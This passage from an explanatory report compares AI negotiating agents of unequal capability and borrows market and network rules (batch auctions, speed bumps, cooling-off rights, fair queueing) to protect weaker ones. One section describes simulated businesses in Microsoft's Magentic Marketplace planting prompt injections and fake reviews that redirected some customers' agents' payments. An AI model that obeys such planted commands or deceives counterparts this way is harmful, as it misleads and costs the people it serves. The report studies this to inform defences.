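Buyers' agents also became less persistent when given generous budgets. They tended to accept the first price within their limit, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. A buyer who sets a large budget can therefore get a worse deal than one who sets a small budget with the same agent.

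Liang and Xu looked for contracts that were expected to lose money for one side, which the agents had been told to reject. When each model negotiated with itself, the older GPT-4o-mini produced such a contract 36 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20 per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle tier of newer models and zero for the three flagships. Both sides used the same model, so a difference in skill can't explain the losses.

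These losses seem to affect older and cheaper models, especially the two in the study that couldn't reason step by step before answering. Buyers had more of these losses than sellers, probably because a buyer has to estimate uncertain sales, while a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs.

### A larger surplus, divided less evenly

A more capable agent may also find a deal that is better for both sides. Suppose two equally matched agents would find a surplus of 40 pounds and take 20 each. If one side upgrades its agent and the new one finds a surplus of 60, the other side gains as long as it gets more than 20. If the stronger agent takes 45, the other side gets 15, which is 5 pounds less than it would have got before the upgrade.

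Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined both effects in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, using more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated a treaty or decided which public projects to jointly fund. The researchers measured each model's general capability by its rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

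More capable agents increased the joint gain, but they also took more from weaker ones. As capability rose across today's leading models, play shifted from fair to exploitative. Choosing a more capable agent therefore doesn't guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

Calling a division exploitative requires a standard for a fair one. For the first two games, a Princeton senior thesis, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), used the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If a seller would accept 60 pounds and a buyer would pay up to 100, the solution is a price of 80 pounds, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400. At 98 pounds, the product is 38 × 2 = 76. For public projects, the thesis used Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party pays according to how much it values the project.

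How much the stronger agent could take depended on the game, but the accounts differ on which game protects weaker agents. The thesis found the clearest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating treaties. In the public-projects game, poor coordination was a bigger problem than exploitation when money was scarce. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that treaty negotiation was more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability.

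The benefits of capability also have limits. Giving a model more computing time to think didn't reliably improve its bargaining. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that when players' interests conflicted strongly, results no longer rose steadily with capability. In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two agents, stronger agents could keep their advantage and sometimes extend it by forming coalitions.

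The wholesale negotiations also help separate the two effects. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents secured 91 per cent of the possible surplus in the lowest tier and 99 per cent in the highest. But with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the total surplus was about the same whether each model faced a copy of itself or the other model, so the stronger model mainly took a larger share.

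### When the more capable model does worse

Negotiations between different companies' flagship models provide the clearest evidence that capability alone doesn't determine how agents split the surplus. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 of them with GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When Gemini bought from Qwen3-Max, it took 79 per cent of the surplus. When they swapped roles, Qwen3-Max took 61 per cent as the buyer. This 18-point difference in the buyer's share is about as large as the 17-point difference between the two mixed pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. In the other two flagship match-ups, swapping roles changed the buyer's share by 7 and 11 points.

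When each model bargained with itself, Qwen3-Max secured slightly more of the possible surplus than GPT-5.2, so it wasn't a weak model overall. Yet it kept only 34 per cent of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5.2, which kept about 41 per cent when it sold to Qwen3-Max. Gemini typically opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to respond passively with its costs plus a margin. The models seem to differ more in disposition than in intelligence. A right-of-way rule that used general rankings to identify the stronger agent would misjudge such a pair.

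Time pressure mattered more than either the model or its maker. The researchers told both agents how much each round of delay would reduce a deal's value to each side. In the GPT pairings, buyers got about 67 per cent of the surplus when each round reduced the value by 10 per cent for them and 60 per cent for the seller, and about 26 per cent when those rates were reversed.

A weaker agent with time to spare might therefore do better than a stronger one in a hurry. In the experiment, however, each agent knew how much the other lost by waiting, whereas a real agent could hide its deadline. When models bargained with themselves, patience, model tier, the level of demand and the order of offers together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for nearly all of that.

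Better information doesn't reliably help either. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models with and without useful clues about the other side, and every model captured less surplus when it had the clues. Grok 4.20 was best at working out what kind of counterpart it faced but only average at profiting from that knowledge.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents could usually state what the other side wanted but didn't use this knowledge consistently from one offer to the next. Opening offers influenced the result more than this knowledge did. Sellers who learned a buyer's budget did profit from it, perhaps because a budget is a single number to aim for, while using subtler clues requires a plan.

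*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared language models with people and with software built for one game. In the study, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, the first can trade it for the second's green chip. The first player then gains 30 cents and the second gains 40.

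The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent considers all the values other players might have and rules out those that conflict with the trades they accept or refuse. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the greatest possible surplus. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 per cent. The Bayesian agents often asked for more chips than they offered, and other players frequently refused these trades. The language models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one.

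Such generous offers look easy to exploit, but the study doesn't show how much a stronger type of player would take from a weaker one, because each group contained only one type. A group's surplus measures how well its players found gains from trade. The results do show that a fairly simple program can outperform a language model at a task designed for it, so a model's size or general intelligence isn't a complete measure of strength.

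The comparison with people is also out of date. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in scenarios from an MBA negotiation course.

### Answering first and misleading the buyer

In a market with many agents, a seller first has to win the buyer's attention. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. In one version, the customers wanted Mexican food and certain amenities, such as outdoor seating, and in the other they wanted to hire contractors. Their agents had to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

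Every model tested strongly favoured whichever business made the first proposal. Customers' agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third. The researchers reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for coming first. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time.

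In effect, the agents chose proposals first come, first served, when they should have chosen on price and fit. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business would gain more by replying faster than by improving what it sells. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their data, which measure how often agents chose each proposal but not how much better a late one would have to be to win.

Another test suggests that customers lose by this. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that with more businesses to contact, agents were more likely to receive a poor offer early and accept it.

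Some simulated businesses also tried to mislead customers' agents with descriptions that invented awards, made up reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text in the hope that the agent will follow them. One description told customers' agents always to choose a particular restaurant, and a stronger version falsely claimed that the restaurant's competitors were under investigation.

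Resistance varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant, although the stronger injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and reviews also worked on the two smaller models.

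The dishonest business didn't need an advanced agent to manipulate others, since a few sentences in its description were enough. A rule requiring stronger agents to yield to weaker ones wouldn't restrain such a business if its own agent were weak. The models that best resisted manipulation weren't always the best at comparing offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the false claims but was among the models most likely to accept the first proposal.

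### Which gaps cost the most

The experiments use different units, so their results can't be added up, but they do indicate which gaps matter most.

| Gap | Cost to the weaker side | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model from the same company | 12 to 13 per cent of the average price, as buyer or seller | Anthropic |
| Weaker model from the same company | 3 points of the surplus as buyer, 14 as seller | Liang and Xu |
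| Weaker model from another company | 1 to 2 per cent of the price as buyer, 7 to 14 as seller | Zhu and colleagues |
| More urgent need for a deal | About 40 points of the surplus between the extremes | Liang and Xu |
| Slower reply | Nearly every sale in the worst cases | Bansal and colleagues |
| Less resistance to false claims | Often the whole payment | Bansal and colleagues |

The first three rows all show weaker models getting worse terms, so that finding is fairly secure within one company's range. Between companies, it holds for large gaps, such as the one between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5, but not reliably for two flagships. Replying slowly is a larger disadvantage, but it depends on a bias in the customers' agents that developers might correct. All of these figures come from simulated deals in which nobody lost real money. Anthropic's participants did exchange goods, but only according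 to the results of a market where every agent ran on Opus.

The evidence conflicts most on whether good instructions can close the gap. They made little difference in either of Anthropic's markets. But *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, where the entrants' prompts were central to the results and warm language affected them too. The entrants probably worked harder on their prompts than employees who chatted for ten minutes. In the wholesale study, changing an agent's stated patience changed its principal's profit. If instructions matter, people who can write good ones, or pay someone to do so, have an advantage even when everyone has the same model.

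It is also uncertain whether the gaps will shrink as models improve. Newer models almost never accept contracts that lose money, so the worst losses may disappear as people stop using older ones. But the division of the surplus may not improve in the same way, since Zhang and colleagues found that even among current models, stronger agents took more from weaker ones as capability rose.

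## Which market rules could keep stronger agents from exploiting weaker ones?

A market's operator can protect weaker agents without making them better at bargaining. It can make a stronger agent's advantage worthless, place a duty on the stronger agent, or change which agents deal with each other. Stock exchanges provide the best evidence on the first approach, because traders there compete on speed and regulators have had to decide whether exchanges may slow them down.

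### Races for outdated prices

Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, is offering a share for $50.00 on two exchanges. News arrives and the price on the first exchange rises to $50.10. Until the market maker withdraws its old offer on the second exchange, a faster trader can buy there at $50.00 and resell at $50.10. This is called latency arbitrage, where latency is the time it takes for a message to arrive and a computer to react. It is exploitation rather than a reward for better judgement, because the market maker may have seen the same news as everybody else and lost only because its message arrived second.

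Exchange records normally leave out failed orders, which hides the losers of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) avoids this problem by using every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 22 per cent of the trading volume in these shares.

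The average race was worth only about 2 pounds. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and much of the money came from slower firms whose outdated offers they accepted before those firms could cancel them. Market makers recover such losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay too. The researchers estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of immediate trades by 17 per cent, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. The $5 billion estimate is less certain because they extrapolated it from nine weeks of trading in London.

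Giving every trader the same equipment wouldn't end the races. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so even if everyone reacted at the same instant, one order would come first and take the whole prize. In about 4 per cent of the London races, the winning message arrived slightly later than a losing one but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

### Handling orders in batches

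In 2015 the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then processes them together at a single price. The market maker's withdrawal would usually arrive in the same interval as the fast traders' orders and take effect before any trade. If it came too late, the fast traders would have to outbid each other, pushing the price toward $50.10 and returning most of the gain to the market maker.

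A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if the interval ended within those 10 microseconds. For an interval of 100 milliseconds, or 100,000 microseconds, the chance of that is 0.01 per cent. At the London rate of 537 races a day, the lead would decide one race in a given share about every 19 trading days, so few firms would pay much for it.

AI agents that run on language models take seconds to answer, so they would need far longer batch intervals. If one agent replies in 2 seconds and another in 10, batches of a tenth of a second would not help the slower one. For that 8-second lead to matter during only 1 per cent of each interval, a marketplace would have to collect offers for 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. That wait would be acceptable to a customer looking for a builder but too long for one looking for a taxi.

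Batching also only partly solves the problem of customers' agents accepting the first proposal they receive. If these agents waited for all the proposals and read them in random order, a business would gain nothing by replying faster. But an agent that still accepted the first proposal it read would be choosing at random, and the customer would be no better off.

The evidence for batch auctions comes mainly from theory and laboratory experiments. In an experiment by Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), trading was cheaper and easier in batch auctions than in a continuous market. The main practical objection is that exchanges and traders would have to rebuild their systems, so exchanges have generally preferred a smaller change.

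### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay between when an exchange receives an order and when it acts on it. The delay can be symmetric, applying to everyone, or asymmetric, applying to traders who want to accept an existing offer but letting the market maker withdraw that offer at once.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) describes a laboratory test of both designs with 56 students at the University of Toronto. In each round, groups of three or four students raced to claim a prize of 100 tokens, while a computer playing the market maker tried to withdraw it. Beforehand, each student received 10 or 20 tokens to spend on speed or keep. Without a speed bump, they spent 75 per cent of their tokens on speed. When a bump delayed only the students, they spent about 60 per cent. When it delayed the computer as well, their spending didn't fall by a statistically significant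 amount.

A fixed delay applied equally to everyone changes nothing because they still arrive in the same order. An online marketplace that made every agent wait an extra second would still leave the fastest agent in front. The asymmetric bump helped the market maker, but the students still had to beat each other, so most of the spending continued. Each additional two seconds of a fixed, asymmetric bump reduced spending by about another 8 per cent.

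Investors Exchange (IEX), an American stock exchange, delays all incoming orders equally, by 350 microseconds, by sending them through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. However, *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, explains that IEX's own software receives prices from other exchanges without this delay. Suppose news of a price change takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX. A trader who reacted instantly would have an order at the start of the coil after 200 microseconds and at the exchange after 550, so the software would have 350 microseconds to cancel or update an outdated offer before the order arrived.

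Studies of real speed bumps disagree about their wider effects. After TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, began delaying incoming orders by 1 to 3 milliseconds in 2015, Chen, Foley and colleagues found that trading conditions got worse across the market, while Anderson, Andrews and colleagues found no overall effect. TSX Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

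### What American regulators allow

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved IEX's design several times, but its *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) blocked a more openly asymmetric one. The exchange operator Cboe wanted to delay incoming orders on its EDGA exchange by up to four milliseconds. Traders with offers already on the exchange could have cancelled or changed them without delay, as Zwirb explains in *SEC Rejects Cboe EDGA Exchange-Proposed Trading Speed Bump*. The SEC found the plan unfairly discriminatory. It also said Cboe hadn't shown why four milliseconds was the right amount of protection, according to CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020).

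In September 2025 the SEC approved a new IEX exchange for options, which are contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell a share at a set price. IEX's software protects a market maker from trading at an outdated price that would lose it money, but lets the trade go ahead if the outdated price is in its favour. Citadel Securities, a market maker and one of the largest high-speed traders, challenged the approval in court, objecting in part that this protection is one-sided. "This rule discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants," its lawyer told the judges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

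The Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge in May 2026. The law forbids only *unfair* discrimination, and the judges accepted the SEC's reasons for treating market makers differently. Market makers must keep offering prices on a very large number of options, and a change in one share's price may force them to update hundreds or thousands of these prices at once. If they lose less to faster traders, they can offer everyone better prices. The protection is also narrow, since IEX's data indicated that it would affect prices for well under 0.001 per cent of the trading day on average (less than a quarter of a second), although the share for some options could reach 0.2 per cent.

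The court had to decide only whether the SEC's conclusions were reasonable, so the ruling doesn't prove that the design will help investors. The options exchange may provide better evidence. It opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles its trades.

These decisions suggest that American regulators will accept a speed bump if it targets outdated prices under a published formula, but not a general head start for one group. The surrounding rules may still change, because in June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the Order Protection Rule for shares (Sidley, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026). That rule generally stops an exchange from completing a trade at a worse price than a "protected" offer on another exchange, and the proposal would delete the term "protected" (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation*,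 2026). Changes could come in early 2027 (Lyudvig, *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, 2026).

Repeal would probably make it easier for traders who dislike IEX's delay to ignore its share prices. It wouldn't directly affect the new exchange, because options come under a separate plan. IEX already has to compete for business, and after ten years it handles a little over 4 per cent of American share trading. A marketplace that slows down strong AI agents would face the same difficulty if they could trade elsewhere.

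### Making bargaining skill worthless

An exchange can remove the advantage of speed by changing when it processes orders, but removing the advantage of bargaining skill requires a different procedure. When several buyers want the same item, a market can use the sealed-bid auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay, so the best strategy is to bid the most the item is worth to them. If two purchasing agents want a shop's last unit, a weaker agent that bids its principal's true maximum does as well as the most capable agent could with the same maximum.

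The auction doesn't help an agent that misjudges what its principal wants, as the agents in Anthropic's book market often did. It also gives the item to whoever is willing to pay most, which may favour rich principals even when their agents are no better.

A market with one buyer and one seller could have each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes through at the midpoint. A seller who would accept 60 pounds and a buyer who would pay up to 100 would trade at 80 if both were honest. But if the seller asks for 60 and the buyer bids only 70, the buyer pays 65. If both misstate their prices, with the buyer bidding 75 and the seller asking for 90, there is no sale and they lose a joint surplus of 40 pounds.

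Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's valuation is private and either could be higher, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. This limit applies to ordinary haggling too, so a sealed procedure could still be an improvement if it lost fewer trades or divided the gains more evenly.

### Duties on the stronger side

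A market can also impose duties on the stronger side without changing how agents bargain. The mildest duty is disclosure. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents disclose their purpose and the principals who authorised them, and that online platforms disclose how they treat agents. A weaker agent could then identify the other party but still couldn't judge whether the price was good. A list of recent prices for the same item would be more useful.

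Disclosure can also hurt the weaker side. Sellers' agents got more money from buyers' agents that revealed their budgets, and a seller could charge more after learning that an agent's principal is wealthy or urgently needs a repair. If the aim is to protect weaker buyers, the duty to disclose should fall mainly on the seller.

A cooling-off period gives people time to catch a mistake their agent missed. Britain's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 provide one for most goods that a consumer buys from a trader online or by phone. The buyer can cancel for any reason until 14 days after the goods arrive. The trader must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though the buyer usually pays to return the goods. The right doesn't depend on how the price was negotiated, so it should also apply when two AI agents negotiated it.

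Suppose a buyer's agent mistakenly pays 110 pounds for an item worth 100 to the buyer, and returning it costs 4. The buyer loses 10 pounds if there is no right to cancel. If there is one, a buyer who notices the mistake loses only 4, and the seller loses its 50-pound profit. This gives the seller less reason to program an agent to exploit mistakes.

The right to return a purchase protects the buyer less when a stronger agent takes most of the surplus without causing an outright loss. At a price of 98 pounds, the buyer still gains 2 by keeping the item, so returning it makes sense only if it is cheaper elsewhere. If another shop charges 80, returning it saves 18 pounds and costs 4. But the buyer has to discover the lower price, and most people in Anthropic's market gave no sign of noticing when a weaker agent had represented them.

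Consumer law also assigns these protections by legal status, which may not match capability. The 14-day right doesn't help a small shop that sells through a cheap agent, even though weak sellers lost more than weak buyers in two studies. A stronger buyer could even use the right against the shop. The buyer's agent could watch prices for two weeks after every purchase, which people rarely bother to do, and cancel and reorder whenever the price fell by more than the cost of a return. The regulations already address a version of this problem by excluding goods whose price depends on movements in the financial markets.

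A duty of care goes further by making the seller consider the customer's interests. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and charging a reasonable price for what the customer gets. An insurer would have to stop its agent from talking customers' agents into overpriced policies, even if those agents agreed to the price.

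This duty is the only one of the three that directly addresses how the surplus is divided, but it requires somebody to decide what a reasonable price is. That is feasible when an insurer has thousands of similar policies and a regulator can inspect its records, but it would be much harder for the sale of a second-hand bicycle. Firms might also refuse to deal with customers' agents if they became liable for those agents' mistakes.

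### Better agents or better-matched opponents

Another way to protect people with weak agents is to give them better ones. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argued in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) for public access to computing power, so that people could run agents that they control and that serve their interests. In 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a similar idea called "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing capacity. Either proposal could support a guaranteed baseline agent, one of a set minimum quality that anybody could use.

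A baseline would work best against obvious mistakes, such as the money-losing contracts that some older, cheaper models accepted. An agent good enough to refuse such contracts is useful no matter how capable the other side's agent is.

A baseline agent would do less to equalise how the surplus is split, because people with money could still buy something better. Going by Liang and Xu's results, a seller who upgraded from GPT-5-mini to match a buyer with GPT-5.2 would gain nearly 6 pounds on a surplus of 40. But if the buyer then upgraded too, the seller could lose some of that gain. Whoever funded the baseline would have to keep improving it to stop the gap from growing. If millions of people relied on the same agent, a trick that fooled it once would work against all of them.

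Alternatively, a marketplace could match agents of similar capability, as online chess sites match players by rating. The delay on TSX Alpha may have helped in a similar way, by accidentally sorting traders by speed. Anderson and colleagues found that TSX Alpha's frequent users sent fewer orders for each completed trade, which is typical of slower traders. They also completed more of their orders, and in larger amounts, than less frequent users.

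Matching agents by strength has a bigger drawback in a market than in chess, where almost any opponent of the right strength will do. A buyer wants a particular item, and the only person selling it may have a much stronger agent. A buyer who gets only 2 pounds of a 40-pound surplus is badly treated, but would get nothing if the marketplace blocked the sale.

The cost of matching is smaller when many sellers offer the same thing. Suppose the lowest price each seller would accept is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100 pounds. With ten sellers, the lowest of these prices averages about 64 pounds. If matching excludes half the sellers, that average rises to about 67. With only two sellers, excluding one raises it from about 73 to 80. Matching therefore makes most sense for standard goods in large markets, but buyers there can easily compare prices, so they need the protection less.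 The marketplace would also need to stop strong agents from posing as weak ones to find easy opponents.

### The Poisoned Apple

Supplying new agents can also make other market rules obsolete. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) show how a new model can leave one side worse off even if nobody uses it. They call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

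In the analysis, two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to represent them. A regulator chooses the market's rules, such as whether the agents know each other's private information, whether they may exchange messages, and how many rounds they have. The regulator predicts which models Alice and Bob would choose under each set of rules and picks the set with the best result. One possible goal is fairness. In games about dividing a sum, an equal split scores 1, a 60:40 split scores 0.96, and failure to agree scores 0.

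In one example, four models are available. Under the fairest rules, Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50, and fairness is 1.00 after rounding. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob may use too. If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore moves to different rules, under which fairness is 0.990 and neither side wants the new model. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46, so Alice gains from releasing the model even though neither side uses it.

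To find out how common this is, the researchers used 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion among 13 models. For each type of game and regulatory goal, they examined every way of adding one model to a smaller set, which gave 53,079 comparisons. Adding a model often helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules and neither side used the new model.

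Allowing the regulator to ban a model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with fairness as the goal, the effect accounted for 25 per cent of the cases in which one side gained and the other lost when the regulator could not ban any models, and 41 per cent when it could ban one. The power to ban gives a new release more ways to alter the outcome, because the regulator's best response is sometimes to ban a different model and change the rules as well. The effect eventually became rarer as the regulator gained the power to ban more models.

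The study has no data from real markets, and its models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind today's. Its regulator also knows how every pair of models would perform and rewrites the rules for tiny improvements, which no real regulator could do. Leaving the rules alone also has a drawback, since the old rules were no longer the best choice after 43 to 53 per cent of releases. Adding a public baseline agent would be such a release, and limiting capability within a matched group would be a partial ban. A marketplace planning either should test it together with its other rules.

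### Which of these are right-of-way rules?

Only some of these market rules make one party yield to another. Most don't require the operator to work out which agent is stronger.

| Market rule | Who has to yield? | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Batch auction | Nobody; small differences in arrival time stop mattering | Which interval each order arrived in |
| Asymmetric speed bump | The trader accepting an existing offer | Each trader's role |
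| Right to cancel | The trader, after the sale | Who is a consumer |
| Duty of care | The firm, if the deal would harm the customer | Who is a retail customer |
| Baseline agent | Nobody | Who needs one |
| Matching by capability | Nobody; unequal agents don't meet | How capable each agent is |

The asymmetric speed bump is the market rule most like a right-of-way rule at sea. When two parties want to act on the same offer, it makes one wait so that the other has time to avoid a bad trade. The reason for favouring market makers also resembles Rule 18, which protects vessels whose work restricts their movement. A market maker with thousands of prices to update is hampered by its work, even if it is a large and sophisticated firm. IEX's version has an advantage over the rule at sea because the delay is built into the cable. Traders can't avoid it, so the exchange doesn't have to catch offenders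 or set a fine large enough to deter them.

A batch auction removes the need for right of way, as a bridge does where two roads cross. A duty of care resembles Rule H1 of *The Highway Code*, which gives more responsibility to those who can do more harm but doesn't settle who goes first. A baseline agent is like the working brakes required on every car. Matching keeps unequal parties apart, as the inshore zones keep small boats away from the ships in a shipping lane.

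A more literal right-of-way rule for bargaining could let the weaker agent name a price that the stronger one may only accept or refuse. If the buyer's agent is weaker and knows that the seller would accept 60 pounds, it can offer 61 and keep nearly all the surplus. But a weak agent often won't know the seller's minimum, so it might offer 95 and give most of the surplus away, or offer 55 and lose the sale. Right of way helps a small boat because its skipper knows how to use the room, whereas an agent that bargains badly may also be bad at choosing a price. The stronger agent could also get around the rule by committing in advance to refuse anything below 98.

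## Which rules could keep shared networks open to weaker agents?

A marketplace has an operator who can choose its rules, but nobody runs the internet as a whole. Millions of computers send data over links they share with strangers. Those links stay usable mostly because of a rule that every computer, whether a student's or a data company's, should send more slowly when a link is full.

### Slowing down when the link is full

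Computers send data in small chunks called packets. If packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them, the router holds them in a queue and drops new arrivals when the queue is full. Many senders treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slow down. A congestion control algorithm determines how much a sender slows down and when it speeds up again.

In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) studied senders that can detect whether their shared link is overloaded, but not how many others use it or how fast those others are sending. The senders still approach equal shares if each one cuts its rate by a fixed proportion when the link is overloaded and raises it by a fixed amount when it isn't.

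Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 units a second, one sending at 80 and the other at 20. The link is full, so both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. They then add equal amounts until the link is full again, reaching 65 and 35. After another round they are at 57.5 and 42.5. The gap between them halves each round, from 60 to 30 to 15.

Halving narrows the gap because it takes 40 from the faster sender and only 10 from the slower one, while the increases give both the same amount. If both senders subtracted the same fixed amount instead, the gap would stay at 60. If the cuts and increases were both proportional, the faster sender would always send four times as much as the slower one.

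Both senders slow down, as two ships do in fog, but the one using more of the link gives up more. Neither is the give-way party, so nobody has to work out which sender is stronger, and a sender can't gain by pretending to be weak.

Philip, Seshan and colleagues point out in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that the proof assumes simplified conditions, in which both senders are equally far from their receivers and lose packets at the same moment. Equal shares also take time to emerge. In the example, a sender that started at 20 and finished after one round would never have got more than 35. An agent that makes brief requests may finish before the rule can help it.

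### Two ways round the rule

A sender can refuse to slow down. Suppose the sender at 80 ignores the overload but still takes half of each increase. The other sender drops from 20 to 10, they split the 10 units this frees, and the rates become 85 and 15. After another round, the rates are 88.75 and 11.25. The sender that follows the rule loses a quarter of its remaining rate every round.

Most internet providers do little to stop fast senders from crowding out slower ones. Their routers forward packets in order of arrival, so a sender that transmits twice as fast as another gets twice as much of the link.

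A sender can also follow the rule and still take nearly all of a link's capacity, because the rule evens out rates between connections rather than between people. If one program opens ten connections and another opens one, the first program gets about 91 per cent of the capacity.

Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, recognised that a network is a commons. Each computer can get more by sending more, but if they all do so, less data gets through in total, and the amount can fall to zero. Such a collapse hurts everyone, as a clash does in case A. A single aggressive sender among many restrained ones is closer to case B, because the link keeps working and only the restrained senders lose. Nagle expected voluntary restraint to work in small groups but tend to fail in large ones.

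Restraint has lasted better than might be expected, partly because large companies have their own reasons for it. A company's connections often compete with each other, and its rivals could retaliate if it took too much network capacity. Companies also want to avoid bad publicity. Google revised one of its algorithms after researchers showed that it could crowd out older ones.

### Letting the router enforce the shares

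Nagle proposed changing the router instead of relying on the senders. The router keeps a separate queue for each sender and takes one packet from each in turn, skipping empty queues. A sender that floods the router only lengthens its own queue and delays its own packets. This method, called fair queueing, needs no fines because senders gain nothing by flooding.

If a router takes one packet from each sender in turn, a sender whose packets are ten times the size of another's gets ten times as much data through. *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) corrects this. The router calculates when each packet would finish if the link carried one bit from each queue in turn, then sends the packet with the earliest finishing time. The sender with small packets then gets about ten of them through for each large one.

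Under max-min fairness, nobody receives more than they request, and the smallest share is as large as possible. Once that share is fixed, the remaining capacity is divided among the others by the same rule. Suppose three senders request 10, 60 and 200 units on a link that carries 100. An equal split would give each about 33, but the first needs only 10, so the other two get 45 each. The sender that requests 200 would still get 45 if it requested 2,000.

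The museum could apply the same idea to its server, which delivers 20 pages a second. If the server alternates between the student's agent and the company's agent, each gets 10 pages a second. The student's 20 pages arrive after 2 seconds, and the company's 400 arrive after 21. Giving the student's agent full priority would deliver its pages only one second sooner. Fair queueing therefore protects the small user almost as well as a right-of-way rule would, and nobody has to decide which agent is weaker.

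Fair queueing requires the router to decide who counts as one user. If each computer gets an equal share, a file server with thousands of visitors gets no more than a laptop. If each program gets a share, people will run more programs to get more shares. Demers and colleagues gave a share to each pair of sender and receiver, although a malicious sender can then claim extra shares by sending to many destinations. Nagle had noticed a similar problem with computers that use false addresses to pose as several computers.

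Fair queueing already exists in ordinary equipment. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, tested it on a commercial Wi-Fi router and found that it made a recent Google algorithm share the link much more fairly. But it works only where someone has switched it on. *An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness* (2019) notes that a full rollout would involve millions of devices.

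### How unequal the shares are

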